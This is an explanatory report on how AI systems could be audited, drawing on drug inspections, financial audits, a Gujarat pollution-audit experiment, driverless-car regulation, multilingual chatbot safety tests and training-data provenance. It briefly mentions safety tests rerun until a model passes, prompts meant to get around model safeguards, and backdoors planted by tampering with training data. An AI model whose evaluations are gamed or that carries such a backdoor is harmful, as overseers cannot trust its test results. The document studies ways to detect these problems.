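FDA inspectors visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and gave it a clean report. In August 2005 Dinesh Thakur, who had investigated the company's data while working there, wrote to the agency. The inspectors returned in February 2006 and found discarded raw data and samples with no logbook entries. The company had had almost three months' notice of this visit, and Thakur had warned FDA that senior managers were at the plants producing documents. In Eban's account, the inspectors found the problems this time because they knew where to look.

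An unannounced inspection in 2004 might have found the refrigerators, but someone would still have had to compare their contents with the reported test dates. It would have helped more against forged paperwork. Thakur's team heard that staff had once backdated a written procedure and left it in a steam room overnight to make it look old. At the time, the FDA could inspect American plants unannounced but gave foreign plants months of warning to avoid diplomatic friction, according to MPR News' *'Bottle of Lies' exposes the dark side of the generic-drug boom* (2019).

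It is less clear whether product tests could have exposed Ranbaxy. In September 2008 FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two plants. In FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008), officials said that every sample they had tested met its specification and that the ban was about the manufacturing process. Eban disputes this, reporting that FDA's own tests had shown Sotret, an acne drug, breaking down long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy blamed the agency's test method at the time, but in its guilty plea it admitted that Sotret was among the adulterated drugs.

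Testing the tablets could have revealed that problem, but only once they had aged. No product test could have shown when staff ran the stability tests or who was in the building. Former employees also told Eban that the company had sometimes used the brand-name drug in place of its own in studies meant to show that the two behaved alike in the body. Independent testing of Ranbaxy's own tablets might have revealed the difference. Kathy Spreen, an executive in the US office, became suspicious from the results alone, because the two sets of blood measurements matched too perfectly. She spent months asking for the underlying data and never received it.

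### A "superior" peanut plant

In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB) inspected a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated its food safety "superior". The company's peanut products later caused a salmonella outbreak with more than 700 reported cases. The Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* cites an estimate of over 22,000 total cases, nine of them fatal.

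Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a law firm's reprint of a New York Times article, describes the audit. The plant paid for the visit and knew the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to do the audit. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. He confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products but did not ask for the salmonella results. The plant's records showed positive results going back to June 2007.

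Marler's *Preview of FDA Form 483 Inspectional Observations of Peanut Corporation of America* lists twelve occasions on which an outside laboratory found salmonella in the company's product, and the company had it retested and shipped it when a negative result came back. A negative retest did not cancel the earlier positive, because if 1% of portions carry salmonella, a second sample of 20 will come back clean about 82% of the time.

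Customers did not see these results. Kellogg, one of them, relied on audits, certificates summarising the supplier's laboratory tests, and some testing of its own. Prosecutors showed that the supplier's officials had fabricated several certificates for products that had tested positive or had never been tested.

An unannounced visit might have shown a dirtier plant, but the auditor could have learned more by asking for the salmonella results or sending samples to a laboratory he chose. A more demanding audit could also find the weaknesses. Nestlé sent its own auditors to the Blakely plant in 2002, and they found rodent droppings and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella (CIDRAP News, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*, 2009). In 2006 they found at least 50 dead mice in and around a Texas plant belonging to the Blakely plant's owner (Alonso-Zaldivar,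 *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak*, 2009). Nestlé USA rejected the company as a supplier.

### What carries over to AI

A drug maker can judge a batch by its process because it has a fixed specification for the product and measured limits for the process. The specification might require each tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. Experiments have shown which mixing times and temperatures keep tablets within that range. An AI developer can specify a single behaviour, such as refusing 99% of requests for nerve-agent instructions, but can't specify everything a chatbot might do. During training, engineers measure the model's prediction error and many other things, but they know of no range for these measurements that guarantees the finished chatbot will reliably refuse such requests.

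A drug maker also produces the same medicine many times and can check whether the results stay the same, while an AI developer may carry out a large training run only once. Cen and Alur observe that one procedure can produce quite different models, which makes a single success even weaker evidence that the procedure is reliable.

FDA's advice to set tight process limits for products that nobody can fully characterise depends on the manufacturer being able to find out which limits matter. That weakens the case for applying the advice to language models, even though they fit the description well.

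AI is easier to test than medicine in one respect. Testing a chatbot does not use it up, and an assessor who tests one copy does not need to sample the others. Most of the variation that matters is in what users type.

Some parts of AI development are closer to manufacturing. Suppose a developer filters documents about nerve agents out of its training data. It can measure the filter's miss rate on a labelled sample, set a maximum, and record the rate for each new batch of data. An assessor could audit the filter in much the same way as an inspector audits a steriliser. Someone would still have to test how much information about nerve agents the finished model can provide, because the miss rate doesn't measure that.

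The precautions against false records are easier to apply to AI. An assessor who receives a table of safety results can ask for the full transcripts with timestamps, including those of failed runs. A developer that repeats a test until the model passes is doing what Peanut Corporation did with its positive samples. This is easier to spot if a protocol fixes the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand. The assessor can also have an independent party store a copy of the released model. Stored weights do not degrade as tablets do, so someone could repeat the developer's tests on exactly the same model years later.

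## Financial audits: written rules for when results alone are not enough

Drug regulators expect both product tests and process checks. Financial auditors also combine the two, but they have more choice about the mix. Written standards specify when checking a company's figures is not enough and auditors must also test the process that produced them.

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2301* divides audit work into two kinds. Substantive procedures check the figures, for example by comparing a recorded sale of £4,000 with the signed delivery note. Tests of controls check the company's safeguards, such as a rule that a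 second person approves every payment.

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting the documents they leave behind, and performing the control again. To perform a control again, an auditor might take a batch of old payment requests, apply the approval rule to each, and compare the results with what the company decided. Asking staff is never enough by itself. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* points out that watching staff covers only that moment, and that people may work differently when someone is watching.

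### How far controls can replace checks of the figures

Evidence that controls work lets an auditor check fewer figures. Auditing textbooks express this as a product:

$$\text{chance of approving wrong accounts} = R \times D$$

Here $R$ is the chance that a material error arises and gets past the company's controls, and $D$ is the chance that the auditor's own checks then miss it. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% overall chance of missing a material error. If the controls are weak and $R$ is 50%, $D$ can be at most 10%. If tests of controls justify lowering $R$ to 10%, $D$ can rise to 50%. If a material error would mean that 1% of entries are wrong, the auditor needs a random sample of 230 entries in the first case and 69 in the second. The arithmetic is more precise than its inputs, because the auditor sets $R$ by judgement rather than measurement.

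Taken literally, the formula would let the auditor stop checking figures once $R$ fell to 5%. The PCAOB forbids this for any significant account, as does ISA 330, the international counterpart of its standard. FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the UK audit regulator's version, gives two reasons: auditors may misjudge the risks, and controls have limits, including that managers can override them.

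The international rule may soon change. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standards board, summarises a proposal by the IAASB, which writes the international standards. The proposal would let auditors rely on tests of controls alone if the risk is not among the higher ones and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. Comments close on 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*), and the target for the final text is late 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026).

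Correct figures, however, are not evidence that controls work. Two hundred sampled payments may all be right because the staff were careful that year, even if nobody approved any of them. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to test a control directly before they rely on it. Under the FRC text, errors do count as evidence against the controls. Forty chatbot updates that all pass a refusal test likewise do not show that anyone reviewed them, because the updates may have been harmless anyway.

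### When auditors must test controls

An auditor who does not plan to rely on controls can often leave them untested. But the US and international standards both require auditors to test controls wherever "substantive procedures alone cannot provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence". The PCAOB's US standard also requires this when the auditor needs to know that information used in other checks is accurate and complete. The PCAOB amended its standard in 2024 to deal with software-assisted analysis but kept both rules.

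The typical case is a business that records its transactions only electronically. For example, a phone company's system may log each call, look up the price, bill the customer and add the amount to revenue. An auditor can pick a bill and recalculate it from the call log. But if the system failed to log some calls, or someone altered the log, the bill and the log would still agree, and there would be no paper record to compare them with. The auditor has to find out who can change the log or the price list, whether someone approves those changes, and whether the number of calls billed matches the number the network equipment carried. The PCAOB warns that improper changes are more likely to escape notice when records are only electronic and the controls over them do not work.

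Automation also makes some controls easier to test. Under the FRC text, auditors can expect an automated control to keep working in the same way until someone changes the program or its data. An auditor who has confirmed once that the billing system rejects calls without a price may then concentrate on who can modify the system. An AI assessor could take the same approach to release software that blocks unapproved updates.

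The PCAOB gives estimates from complex models as another example. A bank's accounts include an estimate of the loans that customers will fail to repay. The auditor cannot check this estimate against defaults that have not happened yet, so part of the evidence has to come from how the bank chose its data and assumptions and who challenged them.

### Existence and completeness

Auditors divide a set of accounts into assertions, the separate claims a company makes by publishing a figure. The PCAOB lists five categories. Existence or occurrence means that recorded assets are real and recorded transactions took place. Completeness means that nothing is missing. The other three are that the amounts are right, that the company has rights to its assets and owes the debts it records, and that the accounts describe everything properly.

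An auditor must check existence and completeness in opposite directions. Suppose a furniture company numbers each delivery and records the sale in a ledger under that number.

| Number | Sale in the ledger | Goods on the delivery note |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| 102 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| 103 | £6,000 | No delivery note |
| 104 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| 105 | No entry | £6,000 |
| Total | £15,500 | £15,500 |

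To check that the recorded sales occurred, the auditor looks for a delivery note for each ledger entry. This exposes sale 103, which the company may have invented, but not sale 105, which is missing from the ledger. To check completeness, the auditor looks for a ledger entry for each delivery note, which exposes 105 but not 103. Comparing the totals would not expose either problem.

An auditor could verify every sale in the ledger and still not learn whether any were left out. Auditors therefore decide whether to start from the ledger or from outside records based on which error is more likely. A company that wants to impress investors has a motive to invent sales and leave out debts, so auditors usually start from the ledger when checking sales. For debts, they look outside the ledger, for instance at bills the company paid shortly after the year ended.

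Completeness is harder to test than occurrence because the source records may also have gaps. If a driver took a sofa away without a delivery note, checking the records in either direction would not reveal it. The auditor could look for gaps in the numbering, count the stock or compare sales with money received, but would also want to know whether goods can leave the warehouse without a note. The FRC text therefore suggests that tests of controls may be best for checking the completeness of revenue, and substantive procedures may be best for checking its occurrence. An assessor looking for unlicensed books in training data has the same problem, and has to start from the data instead of the folder of licences.

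### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also tell readers how much confidence to have in their conclusions. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor states an opinion directly, for example that the accounts give a true and fair view. A review, which many companies commission for their half-year figures, gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for implausible numbers, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures are materially wrong.

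A limited conclusion can sound stronger than it is, because someone who did little work is also unlikely to find a problem. The report therefore has to describe the work done. The standards don't give a percentage for either limited or reasonable assurance, so reasonable assurance is not the same as the 95% bound from the rule of three. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels for AI audits serve a similar purpose.

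### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. A trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts in Asia. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts up to 2018 with reasonable assurance.

The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. The failure was in a substantive procedure for checking one of the simplest claims in the accounts, that the cash existed. The US standards, which did not govern this audit, rank evidence an auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else. PCAOB's *AS 2310* lists cash among the items for which outside confirmation can provide reliable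 evidence. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new public-interest audit clients, a category that includes listed companies.

Wirecard paid EY's fees, as audited companies normally do, which gave EY a reason not to upset its client. But Wirecard also paid KPMG for a special investigation, and KPMG still reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the balances. We cannot tell from this case alone how much the fees contributed to EY's lapse, as opposed to carelessness or a clever fraud.

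### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised experiment on pollution audits, run with the state regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions in three visits. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

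The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the existing system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

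Near the end of the second year, they also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the existing system, to measure how accurate its auditors' reports were. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found 59% over it. Emissions vary, so honest auditors would sometimes disagree with a later reading, but their errors would not cluster just below the limit as these did.

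| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the change.

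Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were harsh mainly for extreme violations. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

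### Which remedies the experiment supports

The experiment supports the four changes as a package but cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail alone. For example, auditors paid a higher fee without repeat readings could keep the extra money. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

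There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, although something else could have changed then. Under the existing system, auditors also reported more accurately after a college repeated readings at one of their plants. This suggests that the prospect of a second measurement matters by itself.

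The results are also a reason to doubt some milder remedies. Gujarat already required certification and a change of auditor after three years, but 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted fees set in advance.

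For AI, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results support doing more than disclosing financial ties, but randomly assigning auditors may be harder when there are few developers and few qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as auditors of an AI company would.

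Repeating earlier checks, as financial auditors do, would be easiest with behavioural tests, if someone has stored the model. A second team could also retrieve the same approval records. Interviews are harder to repeat, because staff who have already answered one auditor's questions know what the next one will ask.

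## Driverless cars and chatbots: following the rules of each place

The auditors in Gujarat measured every plant against one state's limits. Driverless cars and chatbots operate in many places with different rules, so an assessor has to know what each place requires before judging whether a product complies there.

The rules for passing a stopped school bus vary by place and change over time. When a bus lets children off on a four-lane road without a median, an oncoming driver has to stop in Texas but not in California, which exempts roads with two or more lanes in each direction. In Germany, drivers may pass a school bus standing at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Georgia exempted oncoming drivers on the far side of a centre turn lane in 2018, then removed the exemption in 2019. A car that behaves correctly in Los Angeles could therefore break the law in Austin,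 and a test written for Atlanta in 2018 would have accepted illegal driving a year later.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a human driver, words its requirements according to how an assessor can check them. It uses "the system shall" for things the system should do in every relevant test, and "the system shall be designed to" for things that are hard to verify from performance and easier to verify by examining the design. The duty to follow national traffic rules has the second wording. According to the introduction, full compliance may not be achievable because the rules are so complex and differ so much between countries. The regulation relies on the driver to make up for this, but a driverless car has no driver to do so.

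### What the EU tests and what it audits

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of driverless vehicles that work within a fixed area, run along a fixed route or park themselves. It requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates, but does not list those rules. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains much of the regulation to manufacturers and authorities but gives no guidance on this requirement.

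The regulation combines several methods:

| What the manufacturer has to show | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle keeps its lane, changes lanes safely and avoids collisions | Tests on a track |
| It handles junctions and roundabouts and obeys national traffic rules | Tests on the road |
| It reacts safely when a component fails | Tests with simulated faults |
| It copes with situations that are hard to stage | Simulation, if the manufacturer has shown that the simulator matches physical tests |
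| It is safe in conditions that nobody tested | Review of the manufacturer's analysis |
| Staff follow the company's safety procedures | Audit of the safety management system |
| It stays safe after sale | Reports on vehicles in service |

Simulation cannot replace the compulsory physical tests. For traffic rules, these cover speed limit signs, traffic lights, officers directing traffic, pedestrian and cyclist crossings, roadworks, and motorway entries, exits and toll stations. The authority leaves out situations the vehicle is not designed to meet and can add others. School buses are not on the list, so a German authority would have to add a test to check the walking-pace rule.

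According to Recital 5 of the regulation, driving systems are too complex for tests alone to be enough, so the manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in all relevant situations and throughout its life. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible safety target. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles, whereas the compulsory lane-keeping test has a minimum length of five minutes. Manufacturers may choose a different target, and Ciuffo and colleagues note that it can even be qualitative.

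The documents must explain how the system's decisions comply with national traffic rules. The authority spot-checks whether the reasoning makes sense and whether the manufacturer has built what it described. Some confidential analysis stays at the manufacturer's offices, where assessors can read it.

The audit of the safety management system examines the manufacturer's organisation. The manufacturer has to show that its procedures, training and tools are up to date and that staff use them. It also has to arrange regular independent internal audits, collect incident data and have a way to correct problems in vehicles already on the road. The manufacturer needs a certificate for this system, valid for at most three years, to get a vehicle approved. The procedures must keep vehicles compliant throughout their lives, which ought to include noticing when a country changes its traffic law. However,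 the regulation's examples are worn sensors and new traffic scenarios, so an auditor would have to remember to ask about new laws.

Tests can do more when a vehicle's task is limited. A car park has few traffic rules, for example, so a short list of tests can cover most of them. Until a 2026 amendment, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. To lift this limit for cars that park themselves, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added a special set of tests. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking themselves. In one test, another vehicle passes just as the car would pull out of its space. In a second, the two vehicles reach a junction at about the same time. The approval authority sets the pass marks.

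### UN Regulation No. 185 and China's 398 criteria

UN Regulation No. 185 covers a wider range of vehicles, including cars that drive themselves on a motorway but may ask a person to take over. Governments approved it in June 2026 at the UN forum for vehicle standards. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted after that unless more than a fifth of those countries object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

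Under the regulation, a driving system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer presents its evidence for this in a structured argument called a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as a mixture of simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's analysis of possible situations to see whether it covers the reasonably foreseeable ones. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers have to use the same three kinds of testing to show that the system follows traffic rules.

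The UN rules give less weight to fixed tests than the EU's do. In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One reason may be that countries applying the regulation recognise each other's approvals. A detailed test of Japanese road rules would be little use to a Spanish authority, but authorities in both countries could use an account of how the manufacturer deals with local law.

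The drawback is that a requirement can end up with no matching check. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK submitted a paper in September 2026 reporting that several requirements in No. 185 had no specific assessment provisions. The UK also found provisions for assessing things that the regulation did not require.

China has developed a much more detailed test, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance for ADS-Equipped* (2025). The test divides driving into 12 tasks and sets 398 criteria for judging whether a vehicle obeys the rules. Testers use simulation, closed sites and public roads. A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security developed the method after finding that automated vehicles followed traffic rules inconsistently during testing. China is using it in a pilot for cars that can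 ask a driver to take over.

Anyone can check a list of 398 criteria for missing rules, and every manufacturer is tested on the same criteria. But the list covers only one country, and someone has to revise it whenever the law changes. Showing a failure rate below 1% on each criterion would also take almost 120,000 trials. The two approaches are compatible, since a manufacturer could include results from the Chinese test in a UN safety case. China's delegate said in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

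### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel came across a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position.

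The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. By 20 November the district had counted 19 such incidents involving Waymo cars since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In December Waymo issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software change it had already installed by 17 November.

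The district recorded further illegal passes in December and January, after the change, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. According to the board's preliminary report, one of the January incidents involved a different kind of error. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had its signals on, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

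An audit of Waymo's list of traffic rules would probably not have prevented these incidents. Every US state requires drivers to stop for school buses in at least some situations, and the car in Atlanta did stop at first. The cars had trouble applying the rule when the signals were hard to see, or staying stopped until the bus had finished its stop. An assessor could test this with real buses parked at awkward angles, but would also have to include the remote assistants, since testing the software alone would not reveal their mistakes.

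Even a sensible test could have missed the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 500. A test with 300 buses would show no failure about 55% of the time, while a fleet that met 10,000 buses would pass about 20 illegally. Monitoring in service is therefore important, but it has to record the relevant behaviour. A European Commission paper from October 2026 proposes indicators such as the distance to the vehicle in front, which distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well in a large US dataset. A car that drives slowly past a school bus without hitting anyone may look normal on that measure. The bus cameras in Austin caught the violations because they recorded whether cars broke this rule. They also belonged to the school district, so Waymo did not control what they recorded.

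### Chatbots across languages and laws

Laws on chatbots differ in similar ways. A 2025 New York law requires companion chatbots to remind all users, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. A California law passed the same year requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. Illinois bans AI from providing therapy but allows therapists to use it for administrative work.

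There is more evidence on how chatbots behave in different languages than on whether they follow local law. In February 2025, government AI institutes and partner bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The results, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, showed that safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and were slightly weaker overall outside English. Human reviewers and the AI model used as a judge also disagreed about some answers, and how much they disagreed varied by language, so some of the apparent differences in safety may come from how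 the answers were graded.

A later joint exercise extended the work to AI agents, with tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores.

Translating a prompt doesn't change which law applies. A question in French could come from Paris, Montreal or Dakar, so a test in French also has to specify the user's location. Local testers may also think of questions that others would not. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views. Translated prompts about crime and privacy would not have revealed this.

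### Testing 4,000 combinations

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in 40 jurisdictions and four languages, and each jurisdiction has its own version of 25 rules, on matters such as reminders, therapy and advertising to children. The company claims that the chatbot breaks each rule less than 1% of the time, in every jurisdiction and every language. The number of combinations to test is

$$40 \times 25 \times 4 = 4{,}000$$

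At 300 trials each, a full test needs 1.2 million trials. A computer can run these easily, but judging the answers is harder. If a person spent one minute on each answer, judging them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one full-time employee. An AI judge would be faster, but someone would have to check its verdicts in all four languages. The company would also need new results after each significant change to the chatbot.

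Even then, the results would be hard to interpret. If the true failure rate were 0.1% everywhere, well within the claim, about a quarter of the combinations would still show at least one failure in 300 trials, and the assessor would have around 1,000 apparent problems to follow up. If the rate were exactly 1% everywhere, nearly 200 combinations would pass with no failures.

At the other extreme, the assessor could run just 300 trials in total, choosing a combination at random each time. If there were no failures, the average failure rate would probably be below 1%. But the chatbot could still fail every time in up to 40 of the 4,000 combinations, for example because the company had overlooked one jurisdiction's rules on therapy and advertising to children.

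A stratified sample, which sets aside some trials for each group, is a better compromise. With three differently worded trials for every combination, the assessor needs 12,000 in total, 1% of the full test. If none fails, the results support these limits:

| Group | Trials in the group | 95% upper bound on its average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One rule | 480 | 0.6% |
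| One jurisdiction | 300 | 1% |
| One combination | 3 | 63% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that all combinations matter equally. Three trials will expose a combination that fails every time, as it might if the company did not know about the rule. They have only a 27% chance of exposing one that fails a tenth of the time. The sample can therefore support a claim about the average in each jurisdiction, but not the company's claim about every combination.

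An audit can help find rules that the company has missed or misunderstood. A careful company would keep a table with an entry for each of the 25 rules in each of the 40 jurisdictions, recording what the law requires, any exceptions, the date it took effect and who checked it. The table has 1,000 entries instead of 4,000 because the law does not usually depend on the language of the conversation. The auditor can check a sample of entries against the law, and a sample of laws against the table to find missing entries.

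The auditor should check separately whether staff keep the table current, since it can be accurate on the day of the audit and out of date a month later. The auditor could sample the past year's legal changes from official publications and see whether staff updated the table before each change took effect. The auditor should also find out how a new entry reaches the chatbot, because a correct table won't help if the engineers never see it.

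| Problem | Audit of the table | Three trials per combination |
|---|---|---|
| The company has missed a rule | Likely to find it if the auditor starts from the law | Finds it if the tester knows the rule |
| A law changed last month | Finds it if the auditor samples that change | Finds it if the tester's answers are up to date |
| The chatbot applies the wrong jurisdiction's rules | Unlikely to find it | Finds it if the trials vary the user's location |
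| The chatbot breaks a rule occasionally, in one language | Cannot find it | Usually misses it |

The tester needs a source of correct answers that does not depend on the company. If the tester marks the chatbot against the company's table, they will accept a wrong answer whenever the table contains the same error. The cheapest solution is for a lawyer in each jurisdiction to write some of the expected answers without seeing the table.

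To test for rare failures, the assessor can add trials for the combinations where mistakes would do the most harm or where the audit found weaknesses. Giving ten of these combinations 3,000 trials each would bring the total to 42,000, still under 4% of the full test. If no trial failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1% for each of the ten.

All this is harder if the chatbot learned local rules only from its training data, because there may be no table for an auditor to read. Regulators have a similar problem with cars in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding where to steer. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for such cars, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of an accident. A chatbot's maker could still write a table of local rules and test the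 model against it, which would at least give an auditor a record of what the company thinks the law requires.

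## Training data: proving where a model's data came from

If a chatbot learned local rules only from its training data, an auditor who wants to know where its answers came from has to ask about that data. Other people may want to settle four different claims about the data, and evidence that settles one can be useless for the others. A novelist may want to prove that a developer used her book, and the developer may want to prove that it did not. Investors may want to know whether the developer obtained all its data lawfully, and customers whether anyone tampered with it.

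| Claim | What outputs can show | What an audit can add |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used this book | Long recited passages are strong evidence | A copy in the stored training set |
| The developer did not use this book | Very little, because models cannot recite most of their training data | A search of the training set, if the auditor can tell that it is complete |
| The developer obtained all its data lawfully | Nothing about permission | Licences, invoices and download logs |
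| Nobody tampered with the data | A backdoor, if a tester happens to use the trigger | Records of where the data came from and who could change it |

### What a model can recite

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of certain books open models could reproduce. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, which is strong evidence that the book was used to train it.

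The first Llama model of similar size reproduced only 4.4% of the same book, even though Meta had said it trained that model on Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the researchers took their samples. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore poor evidence that the developer did not train on it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that even deliberate attempts to extract training data cannot recover every item.

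Testers can also mistake the source of a passage, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may be copying from a page they have just fetched. This distinction matters in a case that a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought against Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. An advocate general, who gives the EU's Court of Justice non-binding advice, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer questions (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). A tester who wants evidence about training should turn off web search.

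A summary is weaker evidence that a model was trained on a book than a recited passage is. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned enough to do so from Wikipedia.

### Guessing what was in the training set

Membership inference looks for subtler traces of training examples. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on other examples. With language models, researchers usually start from the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text and tends to be lower for text from the training set.

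Large language models typically process each document only once or a few times, so they respond only slightly differently to texts they were trained on. An attack that tries to detect this difference can be scored by giving it pairs of texts, one from the training set and one from outside, and counting how often it picks the training text. Guessing would score 50%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on open models with known training data and found that most did barely better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used an attack that needed much more computation, because they trained many models of their own for comparison. It still scored below 70% in realistic conditions.

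An accuser cannot retrain a commercial model with the disputed text left out, so they need some other comparison to estimate the rate of false positives. Zhang, Das and colleagues examine why the usual comparisons fail in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

A common approach is to compare old articles with articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. The model may predict the old ones better just because it learned about the same events from other sources. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. But the developer may have copied the website they came from a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training set and the test has nothing to detect.

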